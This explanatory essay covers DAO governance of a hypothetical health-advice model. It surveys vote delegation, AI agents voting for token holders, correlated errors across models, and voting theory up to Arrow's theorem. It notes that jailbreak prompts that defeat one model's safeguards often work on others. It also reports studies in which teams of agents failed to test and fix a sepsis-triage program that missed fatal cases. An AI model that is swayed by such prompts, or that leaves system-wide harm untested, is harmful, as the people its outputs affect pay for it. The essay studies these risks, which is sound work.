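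People seem to delegate too much in practice. *Liquid Democracy or Direct Democracy?* (2022) reports two experiments in which participants knew who the experts were, and the experts were better informed. Groups in which everyone had to vote made the most correct decisions, and groups whose members could abstain did almost as well. Groups whose members could delegate did worse. In the experiment for which the researchers could calculate the best strategy, participants delegated two to three times as often as they should have. *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (2025) concludes from this and other research that liquid democracy may be less accurate than both direct voting and ordinary representative democracy.

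These results concern questions with a right answer. How much risk to accept in exchange for quick advice depends on a member's values, so she needs a delegate who shares them, and a more expert delegate may not.

### Who receives delegated votes

Members of real DAOs don't choose their delegates independently. Many use Tally, a website that ranks delegates by voting power by default, so the delegates who already have the most votes are the easiest to find. In *Fairness in Token Delegation*, Messias and Ide examined delegation up to June 2025 and found that 16 delegates controlled more than half of the delegated votes at Uniswap, and 13 did at Compound, which arranges loans. At ENS, which registers names for blockchain addresses, one delegate did.

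Messias and Ide also studied whether delegates share the interests of the people they represent. They matched 391 blockchain addresses to people who had written in DAO forums, and used language models to identify the subjects each person cared about. They state that delegations are often misaligned with members' priorities, but they don't report how often. The method covers only people who write in forums, and it could treat two members as aligned because both write about lethal doses, even if they want opposite policies.

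In *Vote Delegation in DeFi Governance*, Bongaerts, Lambert and colleagues (2025) studied what attracts delegated votes at Uniswap, a decentralised finance (DeFi) platform. They followed 84 wallets that had been among the top five voters in at least one vote between September 2020 and April 2022. On average, the top voter cast 46% of the votes and the top two together cast 65%.

Wallets affiliated with the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz received thousands of times as many delegated votes as other wallets. The ratio is so large partly because most wallets had no delegated votes on a typical day. The researchers also identified the affiliates from the firm's web page about its delegate programme, so some of the votes presumably came from the firm. In the 11 binding votes the firm took part in, an affiliate voted against it only once.

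Bongaerts and colleagues suspect the firm of "window-dressing", which means spreading votes among delegates who appear independent while keeping control. The voting record is weak evidence for this, because the unaffiliated top voters agreed with one another about as often as the affiliated ones did. Bongaerts and colleagues also cite a study of three DAOs in which powerful delegates usually voted the same way as the wider community. But agreement on routine proposals doesn't show what the affiliates would do if the firm badly wanted something that other members opposed.

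Wallets that had made a proposal received about 59 times as many delegated votes as wallets that had not, and getting proposals passed seemed to matter more than the number of attempts. Members may be rewarding good work or simply choosing names they recognise.

More surprisingly, a wallet with 1% more votes of its own received about 1.6% fewer votes from others. Bongaerts and colleagues suggest that members prefer delegates without large holdings because they value decentralisation. Another possible explanation is that large holders keep their tokens in one wallet and vote from a second. Their own votes would then look as if somebody else had delegated them.

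### Who is missing when a community decides about harm

Low turnout matters more when voters differ from non-voters. The comparison of pB with C suggests that they do, because members are more likely to vote if they have large holdings or already follow the subject closely. People who work on a project often meet both conditions. Balietti and colleagues cite a study of 872 DAOs, which found that in about 7.5% of the DAOs, contributors such as developers and administrators had enough votes on average to decide alone. The developers of a health-advice model know a lot about how it fails, but they also have more to gain than most members from releasing it early.

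The people a decision could harm most may be the least likely to take part. A parent caring for a sick child has little time to read proposals, and people without tokens don't appear in the turnout figures. A delegate could speak for them, but people without tokens have no votes to delegate and so no say in who the delegates are.

Even among members, unequal turnout can reverse a decision. Suppose members who together hold 600,000 tokens want the model to keep its warnings, and members who hold 400,000 want to remove them. If 20% of the first group's tokens and 40% of the second group's are voted, the members vote to remove the warnings by 160,000 to 120,000. The vote would meet a quorum of 200,000 tokens, because a quorum is only a minimum turnout and can be met by voters who don't resemble the members who stayed away.

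## AI agents as voters and group members

Members who don't have time to vote could let an AI agent vote for them. This would raise turnout, but if most of the agents run on the same few models, thousands of votes could depend on those models. Agents that work in groups can also overlook harm that a single agent would have dealt with.

### How an agent votes for a token holder

A member delegates her votes to an agent much as she would to a person. The agent reads each proposal, chooses an option and casts the votes before the deadline. Blockful's *AI Delegation on Arbitrum DAO* describes agents that follow the DAO's constitution and "bias prompts", which are written instructions about what to favour. These agents give a reason for each vote and have already voted on the blockchain at ENS. DeGov, a platform for running DAOs, offers each DAO a single agent and always lists it first among the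 delegates. That position could attract many votes because members tend to pick delegates who are easy to find.

Small token holders often abstain because reading a proposal takes more effort than their votes are likely to justify. An agent can read it in seconds, which removes most of that effort. *QOC DAO* (Jansen and Verdot, 2025) proposes introducing agents in stages. People would first score each option against agreed criteria, then agents would do the scoring while people kept the final say, and eventually the agents would decide. The paper cites a study in which AI recommendations raised turnout by about 40%, but that was a simulation, so real members might respond differently.

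Higher turnout is also weaker evidence that people have considered a proposal if the extra votes come from agents. If the health-advice community has a quorum of 200,000 votes and one agent holds 200,000, that agent alone can meet the quorum for any proposal, even one that no person has read.

### The DAO-AI study

*DAO-AI* (Capponi, Gliozzo and colleagues, 2025) tested an agent on 3,383 past proposals from eight DAOs, including Aave, Uniswap and Lido. For each proposal, the agent collected the text and options, the tone of the forum discussion, how votes had built up, and changes in the token's price and the value of deposits around the vote, and looked up similar earlier proposals. A language model, GPT-4o mini, then chose one option and wrote a justification. GPT-4o mini was a small model even when the study came out, and the best models are now far more capable.

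Capponi and colleagues found that the agent chose the winning option 92.5% of the time, compared with an average of 76.6% for people who had voted on at least five proposals. On average, 91% of the voting power and 91% of individual voters had chosen the same option as the agent.

Most of the votes were lopsided, which makes these figures less impressive than they look. The winning option received 94% of the voting power on average, so an agent could do well by recognising which proposals were routine. The gap between the agent and human voters also depends heavily on the measure. On another measure in the paper, average alignment was 91.2% for the agent and 90.8% for people.

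Close votes are a harder test. In the 156 cases where the winning option had no more than 60% of the voting power, the agent chose it only 54.2% of the time. On average in these cases, 67% of individual voters chose the same option as the agent, but they held only 45% of the voting power. The agent was therefore closer to the majority of voters than to the large holders when the two differed.

Without the running tally or the ongoing discussion, the agent still matched 91.7% of the outcomes. It changed its choice on only 4% of proposals when given that information, so it wasn't simply copying the tally.

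However, agreement with a token-weighted majority does not show good judgement about harm. If one member holds 51% of the health-advice tokens, she decides every health-advice vote, and an agent could score 100% by reproducing her decisions, even if one of them was to let the model reveal lethal doses.

The agent's instructions also had little to do with harm. It was to choose whatever would maximise the organisation's long-term growth, and to treat a fall in the token's price or in deposits after a similar proposal as a sign of failure. If a policy raised the price of the health-advice token but led to more poisonings, an agent with these instructions would count it as a success unless somebody mentioned the poisonings in the forum.

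Capponi and colleagues checked only prices and deposits after the votes. In the largest group of proposals, the option the agent supported was followed by a price rise 45.9% of the time, compared with 45.7% for the option the DAO adopted. These figures were almost bound to be similar, because the agent had supported the adopted option in 99% of these cases. Testing the agent's judgement about harm would require past decisions with known effects on users, including people who owned no tokens.

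### How many votes can count as one

Suppose 300 members of the health-advice community hold 1,000 tokens each, and all of them use agents that run on the same model with the same instructions. On a list of holders, they would look like 300 independent voters with 0.1% of the tokens each, but their 300,000 votes would move together, like the voting blocs that Fábrega and colleagues measure. The company that maintains the model could change all of these votes with an update, even if it owned no tokens.

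Agents with different instructions would vote less alike. One member might tell her agent to favour openness, and another might ask for caution. But both agents could still underestimate the same lethal dose, because their estimates come from the same model.

The effect of shared errors has a simple formula. Suppose n voters each make an estimate, their errors have the same variance σ² (a measure of how widely the errors spread), and any two errors have an average correlation of ρ. A correlation of 0 means that one voter's error tells us nothing about another's, and 1 means that the errors always move together. The variance of the average error is

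$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\bigl(1+(n-1)\rho\bigr)$$

For m independent voters, it would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent voters who would be equally informative:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

With 1,000 voters and a correlation (ρ) of 0.2, the effective number of voters is 1,000/200.8, or about five. Adding more voters hardly helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ.

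| Voters | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 9.2 | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 100 | 50 | 4.8 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 91 | 5.0 | 2.0 |

*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) points out that the formula describes averages. A majority vote among 1,000 agents will therefore not be exactly as accurate as a vote among five independent agents. The formula also applies to people, whose errors are correlated when they rely on the same sources.

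### How often different models make the same mistakes

Having members use agents from different companies helps less than one might expect, because different models often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of hundreds of models to multiple-choice questions. For each pair of models, they looked only at questions both got wrong, because two good models will agree on right answers. In a set of 71 models, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In a set of 349 models, the figure was 42%, against 13% by chance.

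Models from the same company or with the same basic design made more similar mistakes. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Better models may therefore make fewer errors while leaving the community more exposed to the errors that remain.

Several papers from 2026 apply the effective-number formula to panels of AI judges, models that grade or label text:

- *SynthAVE* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.36 among 21 judges, which makes them worth about 2.6 independent ones. The correlation was 0.53 within a family of models and 0.34 between families.
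- *RoPoLL* (2026) reports correlations of 0.49 to 0.71 among 13 judges, depending on the test. At those levels, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1.4 to 2 independent ones. The highest correlation came from a test whose reference answers an AI model had written.
- *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) covers nine judges from seven families. As a panel, they did not do meaningfully better than the best single judge.

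The panel in *SynthAVE* outperformed each of its members, but a majority vote can also discard correct answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, yet their majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

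All these tests have reference answers, so they are better evidence of whether agents would misjudge a dose than of how they would weigh a parent's needs against the risk of an overdose. Agents might be more alike on questions of value than they are on these tests, or less.

AI agents can also react alike to news. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), agents that received the same traffic warning shifted their choices in the same direction and avoided the emptier road. People's tendencies varied more, and their use of the roads stayed nearly balanced. One alarming forum post about the health-advice model could similarly sway thousands of agents at once.

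Allen and colleagues suspect that AI agents are naturally less diverse than people. They note that prompts that get around one model's safeguards often work on other models. Someone who found a misleading way to word a proposal might therefore sway most of a community's agents, even if different companies had built them.

### A cap on AI voting power

Xia and colleagues propose that AI agents should never hold more than a fixed fraction τ of all voting power:

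$$\text{votes held by AI agents} \le \tau \times \text{all votes}$$

Suppose agents vote with 300,000 of the health-advice community's tokens, people hold the other 700,000, and τ is 20%. The community could scale the agents' votes down to 175,000, which is 20% of the new total of 875,000.

The cap would work badly if most people didn't vote. If people cast only 70,000 votes, the agents would have 71% of the votes cast without exceeding the cap. Applying the cap to votes cast would solve this by reducing the agents to 17,500 votes, but it would also remove most of the extra turnout they were supposed to provide.

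According to Xia and colleagues, no DAO enforces such a cap. To do so, a DAO would have to know which voters are AI agents, and no current standard for agent identity reliably prevents one agent from posing as several voters or as a person. Even proof of personhood would not be enough, because a member can ask a model how to vote and then cast the vote herself. The cap would mostly restrict agents whose owners disclosed them.

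Arbitrum, a network that processes transactions for Ethereum, has reduced the voting power of one AI delegate. *[RFC] Proposal to Adjust the Voting Power of the Arbitrum Community Pool* records that Arbitrum's DAO had delegated 7 million of its ARB tokens to Event Horizon, a project meant to give a say to members without much money. Event Horizon then switched to AI agents without the DAO's approval. The DAO voted to cut the delegation to 100,000 ARB, returning 6.9 million to its treasury. Event Horizon's community supported the cut, with 189 votes for it and 25 for leaving the delegation unchanged. One delegate argued that the experiment should continue but should not be able to swing major votes. The decision did not restrict any other agents.

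A cap also wouldn't settle who is responsible for an agent's vote. Xia and colleagues note that no current framework assigns liability among the model's developer, the person running the agent and the DAO when an agent's vote causes financial harm.

### Why teams of agents can miss harm

Some groups of agents divide up a job instead of voting on it. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such a team behaves as safely as one agent running on the same model. In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal.

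The agents' goals were to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and to keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient or less. They could not meet both, so they had to choose how many deaths to risk to save money. Of the 100 patients in the final test, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% meant treating at least 27 people, which would bring the average cost to at least $1,445.

The team had eight coders and a project manager that split the work into eight parts. Srinivasan and colleagues ran each version about 30 times on each of five Claude models. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, the share of cases the program caught was 59 percentage points lower when the team wrote it than when the single agent did. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, but only 1 to 5 points for two less capable models.

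The pattern was different in a second task, which was to build a news recommender without spreading misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the others had gaps of 12 to 17. A model's safety when working alone therefore poorly predicts how a team of its copies will behave.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem to others. Agents in teams were less likely to test the whole program, to discover that it was missing patients, and to fix the problem when they found it. They usually kept to their own part of the job, which is reasonable for an agent with narrow instructions but meant that nobody dealt with failures of the whole system.

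The table shows how much each change improved the share of cases caught relative to the ordinary team, averaged across models. The last column compares runs with the same record of testing, discovering harm and trying to fix it.

| Arrangement | Gain over ordinary team | Gain with the same testing, discovery and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24 points | 4 points |
| Team with group chat | 13 points | 3 points |
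| Team with safety lead | 26 points | 6 points |
| Team with safety document | 15 points | 14 points |
| Team with lead and document | 32 points | 12 points |

The safety lead was a coder who was responsible for the safety of the whole program and could change anyone's work. Most of the lead's benefit disappears in the last column, which suggests that the lead helped by getting the team to test the program and fix its failures. The project manager wrote the safety document before dividing up the work, and it seems instead to have made each coder more cautious. Teams reliably returned to the single agent's level only when they had both.

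The evidence for this explanation is good but not conclusive. Another AI model read transcripts to judge whether agents had tested or fixed anything, and in the news task the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models. Also, all the agents were Claude models.

The ordinary team had a leader, the project manager who assigned the work, but no one was responsible for the safety of the result. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the whole system did not fix this, and neither did having agents review one another's work. If a DAO behaves like these teams, declaring that all members share responsibility for the health-advice model won't ensure that anyone tests it for lethal answers.

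### One shared agent or one for each person

The agents in those teams had a common task, but members of a community often want different things. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) studied a situation closer to this in *Worse Together*. They compared a coordinator that served every user with teams in which each user had a separate agent. The tests covered 77 scenarios in four settings and up to five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba.

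In one setting, between 4 and 16 researchers shared a computing budget that was too small for all their jobs. With Claude Opus 5, the coordinator achieved 64% of the best possible result. Separate agents achieved 30% when they could message one another and 7% when they couldn't. With the less capable Sonnet 5, the figures were 32%, 12% and 2%.

Turnout was also lower in larger teams. As teams grew from 4 agents to 16, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever did anything fell from 66% to 10%. For one of the OpenAI models, it fell from 82% to 25%. Agents instructed to vote on every proposal may well do so, but these results give reason to doubt that they would also investigate problems or propose solutions without being told to.

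Adding a team lead improved results at every team size. With an instruction to rank jobs by value, teams of 4 and 8 did better than the coordinator. This was true even when the lead could only give advice, so a group can benefit from leadership without giving the leader control.

A lead was not always necessary. In a second setting, four users' agents competed to get software changes approved before a deadline. Once Opus 5 agents knew the release manager's order of priorities, they did about as well without a lead as with one.

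Clear rules also worked in a simulated clinic, where agents had to find appointments for urgent patients in a full calendar. Teams of Opus 5 agents succeeded in 70.5% of cases, compared with 84.3% for the coordinator. Many agents offered urgent patients a later date instead of moving a routine appointment. With instructions not to do this and to act on information from other callers, such as relatives, the teams succeeded in 95.3% of cases.

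In the last setting, personal assistants arranged group meals and trips, and one user had a particular request, such as eating early because of a medication schedule. The coordinator met the request about twice as often as the teams did. Giving one agent sole control of the final order made almost no difference, because that agent often placed it before reading the others' messages. Blocking the order until the agent had read those messages fixed 73% of the previously failed Opus 5 cases, compared with 46% when the researchers reran the cases unchanged.

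These experiments support giving someone overall responsibility, but not letting the largest token holder decide. The coordinator had no interests of its own, whereas someone with 51% of the health-advice tokens might profit from a policy that harms users. A community could instead vote on its priorities in advance and appoint a removable safety lead who can delay a release until the model passes agreed tests. The safety lead would have more power than other participants, but only over a narrow set of decisions.

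The lead could be an AI agent, since the successful leads in the sepsis task ran on the same model as the coders. Those leads improved their teams by doing checks that nobody else was responsible for. However, a lead running on the same model as the other agents would probably miss a dosing error that they all share, so the community would also need tests based on an independent source, such as a pharmacist's dosing tables.

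## Why group rankings can be inconsistent unless one voter decides

Members can check how often the health-advice model gets a dose wrong, but they still have to choose whether it should answer freely, warn or refuse. If no member holds a majority of the votes, combining the members' rankings of these options can produce an inconsistent group ranking, even if everyone votes and each member's own ranking is consistent.

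### A majority cycle

Suppose three blocs of members rank the options as follows:

| Share of votes | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Answer freely | Warn | Refuse |
| 35% | Warn | Refuse | Answer freely |
| 25% | Refuse | Answer freely | Warn |

Members of the third bloc put warnings last because they think a warning makes users assume that somebody has checked the dose.

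No option is the first choice of a majority, so the community compares them two at a time. Answering freely beats warnings by 65% to 35%, because the first and third blocs both prefer it. Warnings beat refusal by 75% to 25%, and refusal beats answering freely by 60% to 40%. These results form a majority cycle, meaning that whichever policy is in force, a majority would prefer one of the others.

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, discovered such cycles in 1785. The three blocs would produce the same cycle with any shares that let two of them outvote the third, such as 34%, 33% and 33%.

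Now suppose the first bloc has 51% of the votes and always votes together. Answering freely beats both other options and warnings beat refusal, so the cycle is gone. But the group's ranking is now the first bloc's ranking, whatever the other members prefer. In social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups combine their members' preferences, such a bloc is called a dictator.

### How the order of votes picks the winner

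A DAO usually votes on one proposal at a time, so it also compares options in pairs. If the winner of the first vote then faces the remaining option, the order decides the result:

| First vote | Second vote | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings beat refusal | Answering freely beats warnings | Answer freely |
| Answering freely beats warnings | Refusal beats answering freely | Refuse |
| Refusal beats answering freely | Warnings beat refusal | Warn |

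The option left out of the first vote always wins. Someone who sets the agenda can therefore get any of the three policies adopted without owning any tokens, and a Gini or Nakamoto coefficient wouldn't measure this power.

She can even get the group to adopt a policy that every member ranks below the same alternative. Suppose she adds a fourth option, refusing without sending the user to a pharmacist, and every bloc ranks it just below ordinary refusal. She then holds three votes in turn. Warnings beat ordinary refusal 75% to 25%, answering freely beats warnings 65% to 35%, and the new option beats answering freely 60% to 40%. The model therefore stops sending users to a pharmacist, although every member would have preferred ordinary refusal.

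The problem can be worse when options differ in several respects at once. Richard McKelvey showed in the 1970s that a cycle among three options can then extend to all the options, as *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox* (Barbaro and Kurella, 2025) explains.

Letting many people make proposals, as Uniswap does, prevents any one person from holding this power. But somebody can always propose the option that beats the current one. The model's policy could change every month, or it could stay at whichever option was in place when members grew too tired to keep voting.

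### Arrow's theorem

In *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* (1950), the economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether any other way of combining rankings would avoid such contradictions. He proved that none does, given some conditions that look modest. In the modern version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) sets out, there are five:

| Condition | Meaning |
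|---|---|
| Unrestricted domain | The rule works for any rankings the members might have, including rankings with ties. |
| Social ordering | The result is always a consistent ranking of all the options, perhaps with ties. If A is at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, then A is at least as high as C. |
| Weak Pareto | If every member strictly prefers A to B, so does the group. |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | The group's ranking of A and B depends only on how each member ranks A against B, and not on where anyone places C. |
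| Non-dictatorship | There is no member whose strict preferences always become the group's, whatever the others prefer. |

Arrow's theorem is that no rule satisfies all five conditions when there are at least three options and a finite number of voters. His 1950 paper had two conditions in place of weak Pareto: an option must not fall in the group ranking because members rank it higher, and no result may be fixed in advance.

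With three or more options, majority voting meets every condition except social ordering. With only two, it meets all five, but a community that works through a longer list two options at a time faces the problem again. The theorem doesn't assume that votes are equal, so it also covers rankings weighted by tokens, square roots or reputation. Changing the weights changes who can win, but it can't remove the conflict between the conditions. Groups that vote on connected yes-or-no questions have a similar difficulty.

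### How decisive power shrinks to one voter

According to *From Condorcet's paradox to Arrow* (D'Antoni, 2024), most proofs of Arrow's theorem follow one of two strategies. Arrow's 1963 proof starts with a set of voters who can decide the group's ranking and shows that a smaller set can always do so too.

Suppose a rule meets the first four conditions. A set of members is decisive if the community prefers one option to another whenever everyone in the set does, whatever the other members prefer. By weak Pareto, the whole community is decisive.

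If a set of voters can decide how the group ranks one pair of options, it can decide how the group ranks every pair. Suppose the group prefers answering freely to warnings whenever everyone in a set S does and everyone else prefers warnings. Now suppose the members of S rank answering freely first, warnings second and refusal third, while everyone else ranks warnings first and the other two in any order. The group prefers answering freely to warnings because S decides that pair, and it prefers warnings to refusal because every voter does. To be consistent, it must also prefer answering freely to refusal, even if everyone outside S prefers refusal.

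Only the members of S had to prefer answering freely to refusal, and by independence the collective ranking of those two options doesn't depend on where anyone placed warnings. So whenever everyone in S prefers answering freely to refusal, the collective ranking does too, whatever the others think. Repeating the argument with the options in other positions gives the same result for every pair, so S is decisive.

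Power also shrinks. Take any decisive set with at least two members and divide it into two parts. Give the first part the ranking of the 40% bloc, the second part that of the 35% bloc, and everyone outside the set that of the 25% bloc. Both parts prefer warnings to refusal, and together they are decisive, so the group prefers warnings to refusal. That leaves two possibilities:

- The group prefers answering freely to refusal. Only the first part has this preference, so it has got its way against everyone else and is decisive by the previous argument.
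- The group ranks refusal at least as high as answering freely. Since it ranks warnings above refusal, it must also rank warnings above answering freely. Only the second part has this preference, so the second part is decisive.

Either way, a smaller set is decisive. The same argument applies to that set, and because the number of members is finite, repeating it eventually leaves a single decisive member, who is a dictator.

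Majority voting prevents one voter from deciding, but only by giving up consistency. The 40% and 35% blocs can together rank warnings above refusal, but neither can outvote everyone else alone, and the resulting group ranking is a cycle.

D'Antoni's proof shows how to find rankings that produce a contradiction under any rule without a dictator. With three voters, three options and no ties, there are more than 10¹⁶⁸ possible rules. At most eight could satisfy weak Pareto, independence and social ordering. Three of the eight are dictatorships. The others are majority voting, a rule that follows the minority unless everyone agrees, and three rules that do the opposite of what one particular voter wants unless everyone agrees. Each of these five produces a cycle for some set of rankings. *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox* (Livson and Prokopenko, 2025) extends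 this link between cycles and Arrow's theorem to preferences with ties.

### What non-dictatorship allows

Non-dictatorship is a weak safeguard. Suppose one member of the health-advice community holds 499,900 tokens and 1,667 others hold 300 each. She is not a dictator, because the others can outvote her by 500,100 to 499,900. But if even one of them does not vote, she wins. At the turnout common in DAOs, she would decide almost every vote she cared about.

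A voter can also fit the definition of a dictator without having any power. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Zelig, who sits on a committee of three and always adopts the preferences of whoever is next to him. Two of the three members therefore always agree, and Zelig is always one of them, so he counts as a dictator even though he only follows. Arrow's first condition rules this case out because it allows members to have any combination of rankings, but the example is another reason not to infer control from voting records alone.

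### Preferences along a single line

A community that wants to avoid both cycles and dictators has to give up one of the other conditions. It can give up unrestricted domain if its members' preferences follow a suitable pattern.

The best-known pattern is single-peakedness. Preferences are single-peaked if the options lie along a line, each member has a favourite point on it, and she likes options less the further they are from that point in either direction. The health-advice policies run from least to most cautious: answer freely, warn, refuse. The first two blocs fit this pattern, but the third doesn't because it ranks the middle option, warn, last.

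If the third bloc ranked refusal first, warnings second and answering freely third, warnings would beat answering freely by 60% to 40% and refusal by 75% to 25%. The economist Duncan Black proved in 1948 that majority voting always gives a consistent ranking when preferences are single-peaked and the number of voters is odd. The winner is the favourite of the median voter, who is in the middle when voters are lined up by their favourite options. Here, the median voter is in the 35% bloc, which wants warnings.

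Rearranging the line wouldn't make the original rankings single-peaked. Each option is some bloc's last choice, but when preferences are single-peaked, the middle option can't be anyone's last choice. Morreau (2014) makes the same point about Condorcet's example in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem*.

However, a community can't choose its members' preferences. The third bloc has a coherent reason to dislike warnings, and excluding its votes for not fitting the pattern would be unfair. Discussion may help, since the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites evidence that it sometimes brings preferences closer to fitting along a single line. But discussion could also do this by persuading people to ignore a real problem, such as false reassurance.

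### Scores instead of rankings

Rankings contain no information about how much better one option is than another. Suppose each bloc scores the options from 0 to 10 instead:

| Option | 40% bloc | 35% bloc | 25% bloc | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer freely | 10 | 0 | 3 | 4.75 | 3 |
| Warn | 7 | 10 | 0 | 6.3 | 7 |
| Refuse | 0 | 6 | 10 | 4.6 | 6 |

The blocs still have the rankings that produced the cycle, but warnings now win on both measures. A ranking by average or median score can't form a cycle, and neither number depends on the scores of other options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows that ranking options by their median grade satisfies all of Arrow's conditions once they are restated for grades. Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki developed a fuller version of this method in 2007, and in a 2012 interview Arrow acknowledged that his theorem did not cover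 this kind of voting.

Arrow originally left out the strength of preferences because he saw no meaningful way to compare it between people. That comparison is still the main difficulty. One member might give a 7 to any policy she finds acceptable, while another reserves it for policies she thinks are almost perfectly safe. If members' standards can differ widely, a theorem very similar to Arrow's applies to grades too.

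Members can also exaggerate their scores. If the 40% bloc lowered its score for warnings from 7 to 0, the average for warnings would fall to 3.5 and answering freely would win. If the group used medians instead, the same change would lower the median for warnings to 0, and refusal, the bloc's last choice, would win.

Neither the average nor the median prevents a member with a majority of the votes from deciding the outcome. If a member with 51% of the votes scores her favourite option 10 out of 10 and every other option 0, her favourite will average at least 5.1 and no other option can average more than 4.9. The median score for each option is always the score she gave it.

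### Giving up independence

The Borda rule, which the French mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda proposed in the 18th century, gives each option points based on its place in each voter's ranking. With three options, a first place is worth 2 points, a second place 1 and a third place 0. For every 100 votes in the health-advice example, warnings get 110 points, answering freely gets 105 and refusal gets 85.

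The Borda rule always produces a consistent ranking, but it violates independence. Refusal came last, yet removing it from the ballot makes answering freely beat warnings by 65 votes to 35. Adding options can also change the result. If somebody adds two slightly worse versions of refusal, and every bloc ranks them just below the original, refusal wins with 285 points to 260 for warnings and 185 for answering freely. Whoever controls the list of options can therefore have as much power as someone who controls the order of votes. This matters in AI training too, because a common method ranks answers much as the Borda rule does, as *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains.

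Theorists disagree about whether independence is worth keeping. Arrow defended it with the example of a candidate who dies after people have voted. He argued that the choice between the surviving candidates should not depend on whether the death came before or after polling day. Critics such as the political theorist Gerry Mackie reply that a third option can be relevant when it is actually on the ballot. Its place in a member's ranking may also indicate how strongly she feels about the other two.

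Barbaro and Kurella illustrate this with a divided electorate. For the health-advice model, suppose 60% of votes rank answering freely first, warnings second and refusal third, while 40% rank warnings first, refusal second and answering freely third. Majority voting lets the 60% decide alone. Under the Borda rule, warnings win by 140 points to 120 because everyone ranks them first or second.

The Borda rule can thus protect a minority from a majority bloc, but only if the bloc votes honestly. If the 60% rank warnings last and the others don't change their votes, warnings fall to 80 points, refusal rises to 100, and answering freely wins with 120. Borda reportedly replied to this objection that his scheme was for honest people.

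### Ties and lotteries

A community could also relax social ordering by requiring only strict preferences, not ties, to be consistent. Under the simplest such rule, the group prefers one option to another only if every member does, and otherwise the two tie. In the 40/35/25 example, members don't all agree on which of any two options is better, so all three options tie and the existing policy presumably stays.

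The philosopher Allan Gibbard proved in 1969 that any such rule that meets Arrow's other requirements creates an oligarchy, a set of members who get their way whenever they all agree. Each of them can also stop the group from ranking an option above one that she strictly prefers. A large oligarchy will seldom agree on anything controversial. A small one leaves everyone else with little power, and an oligarchy with only one member is a dictatorship.

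The community could avoid this deadlock with a lottery that draws one token at random and adopts its owner's favourite policy. Each member's chance of deciding would equal her share of the tokens, so answering freely would have a 40% chance, warnings 35% and refusal 25%. Nobody would gain by misstating her favourite or by splitting her tokens between wallets.

But after the draw, one member decides alone, and almost everyone else might consider her policy dangerous. A member with 1% of the tokens who wanted the model to reveal lethal doses would have a 1% chance of winning each draw. With weekly draws, she would have a 41% chance of winning at least once in a year.

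### Strategic voting and the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

Arrow's theorem takes members' rankings as given, but members can misstate them. Gibbard in 1973 and the economist Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 independently proved that this problem is also almost unavoidable.

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem concerns rules that use members' rankings to choose a single winner without chance. If members may have any ranking and at least three options can win, then either the rule has a dictator, whose favourite among the possible winners always wins, or a member can sometimes get a result she prefers by misstating her ranking.

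Suppose the option with the most first-choice votes wins, and each bloc in the 40/35/25 example is a single member. If all three vote honestly, answering freely wins with 40%. The member with 35% wants warnings most and free answers least. If she votes for refusal, her second choice, refusal wins with 60%. In most DAOs she could check the running total before deciding.

Here the strategic vote does little damage, since 60% of the votes really favour refusal over answering freely. But strategic voting rewards members who can predict how others will vote, and large holders and professional delegates are probably better at this than a parent who votes twice a year. Strategic voting also makes the result a poor record of what members think about harm.

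Using scores instead of rankings doesn't solve the problem, because Gibbard's more general theorem covers any kind of ballot. It shows that, without a dictator, a member's best vote sometimes depends on how she expects others to vote. There are two useful exceptions. With only two options, a member can't do better than vote for the one she prefers. If preferences are single-peaked and the community adopts the median favourite, a member can't pull the result towards her own favourite by pretending to be more extreme.

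### How often cycles occur

Barbaro and Kurella looked for cycles in 253 national elections in 59 countries, using surveys from 1996 to 2021. About 424,000 respondents had rated parties or candidates on an 11-point scale. The researchers converted these ratings into rankings and compared every pair of options by majority vote.

None of the 212 parliamentary elections had a cycle that prevented an overall winner. One of the 41 presidential elections did, in Peru in 2011, but the cycle disappeared when the researchers weighted the survey to correct for under-represented groups. Of 8,099 possible sets of three parties or candidates, only five formed a cycle. Barbaro and Kurella conclude from earlier research that cycles probably occurred in two other elections, in Denmark in 1994 and the United States in 2016.

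These figures come from surveys, but there is also some evidence from ranked ballots. FairVote's *All RCV Elections in the Bay Area So Far Have Produced Condorcet Winners* reports that every ranked-choice election in the San Francisco area up to its publication had a candidate who beat each of the others by majority vote.

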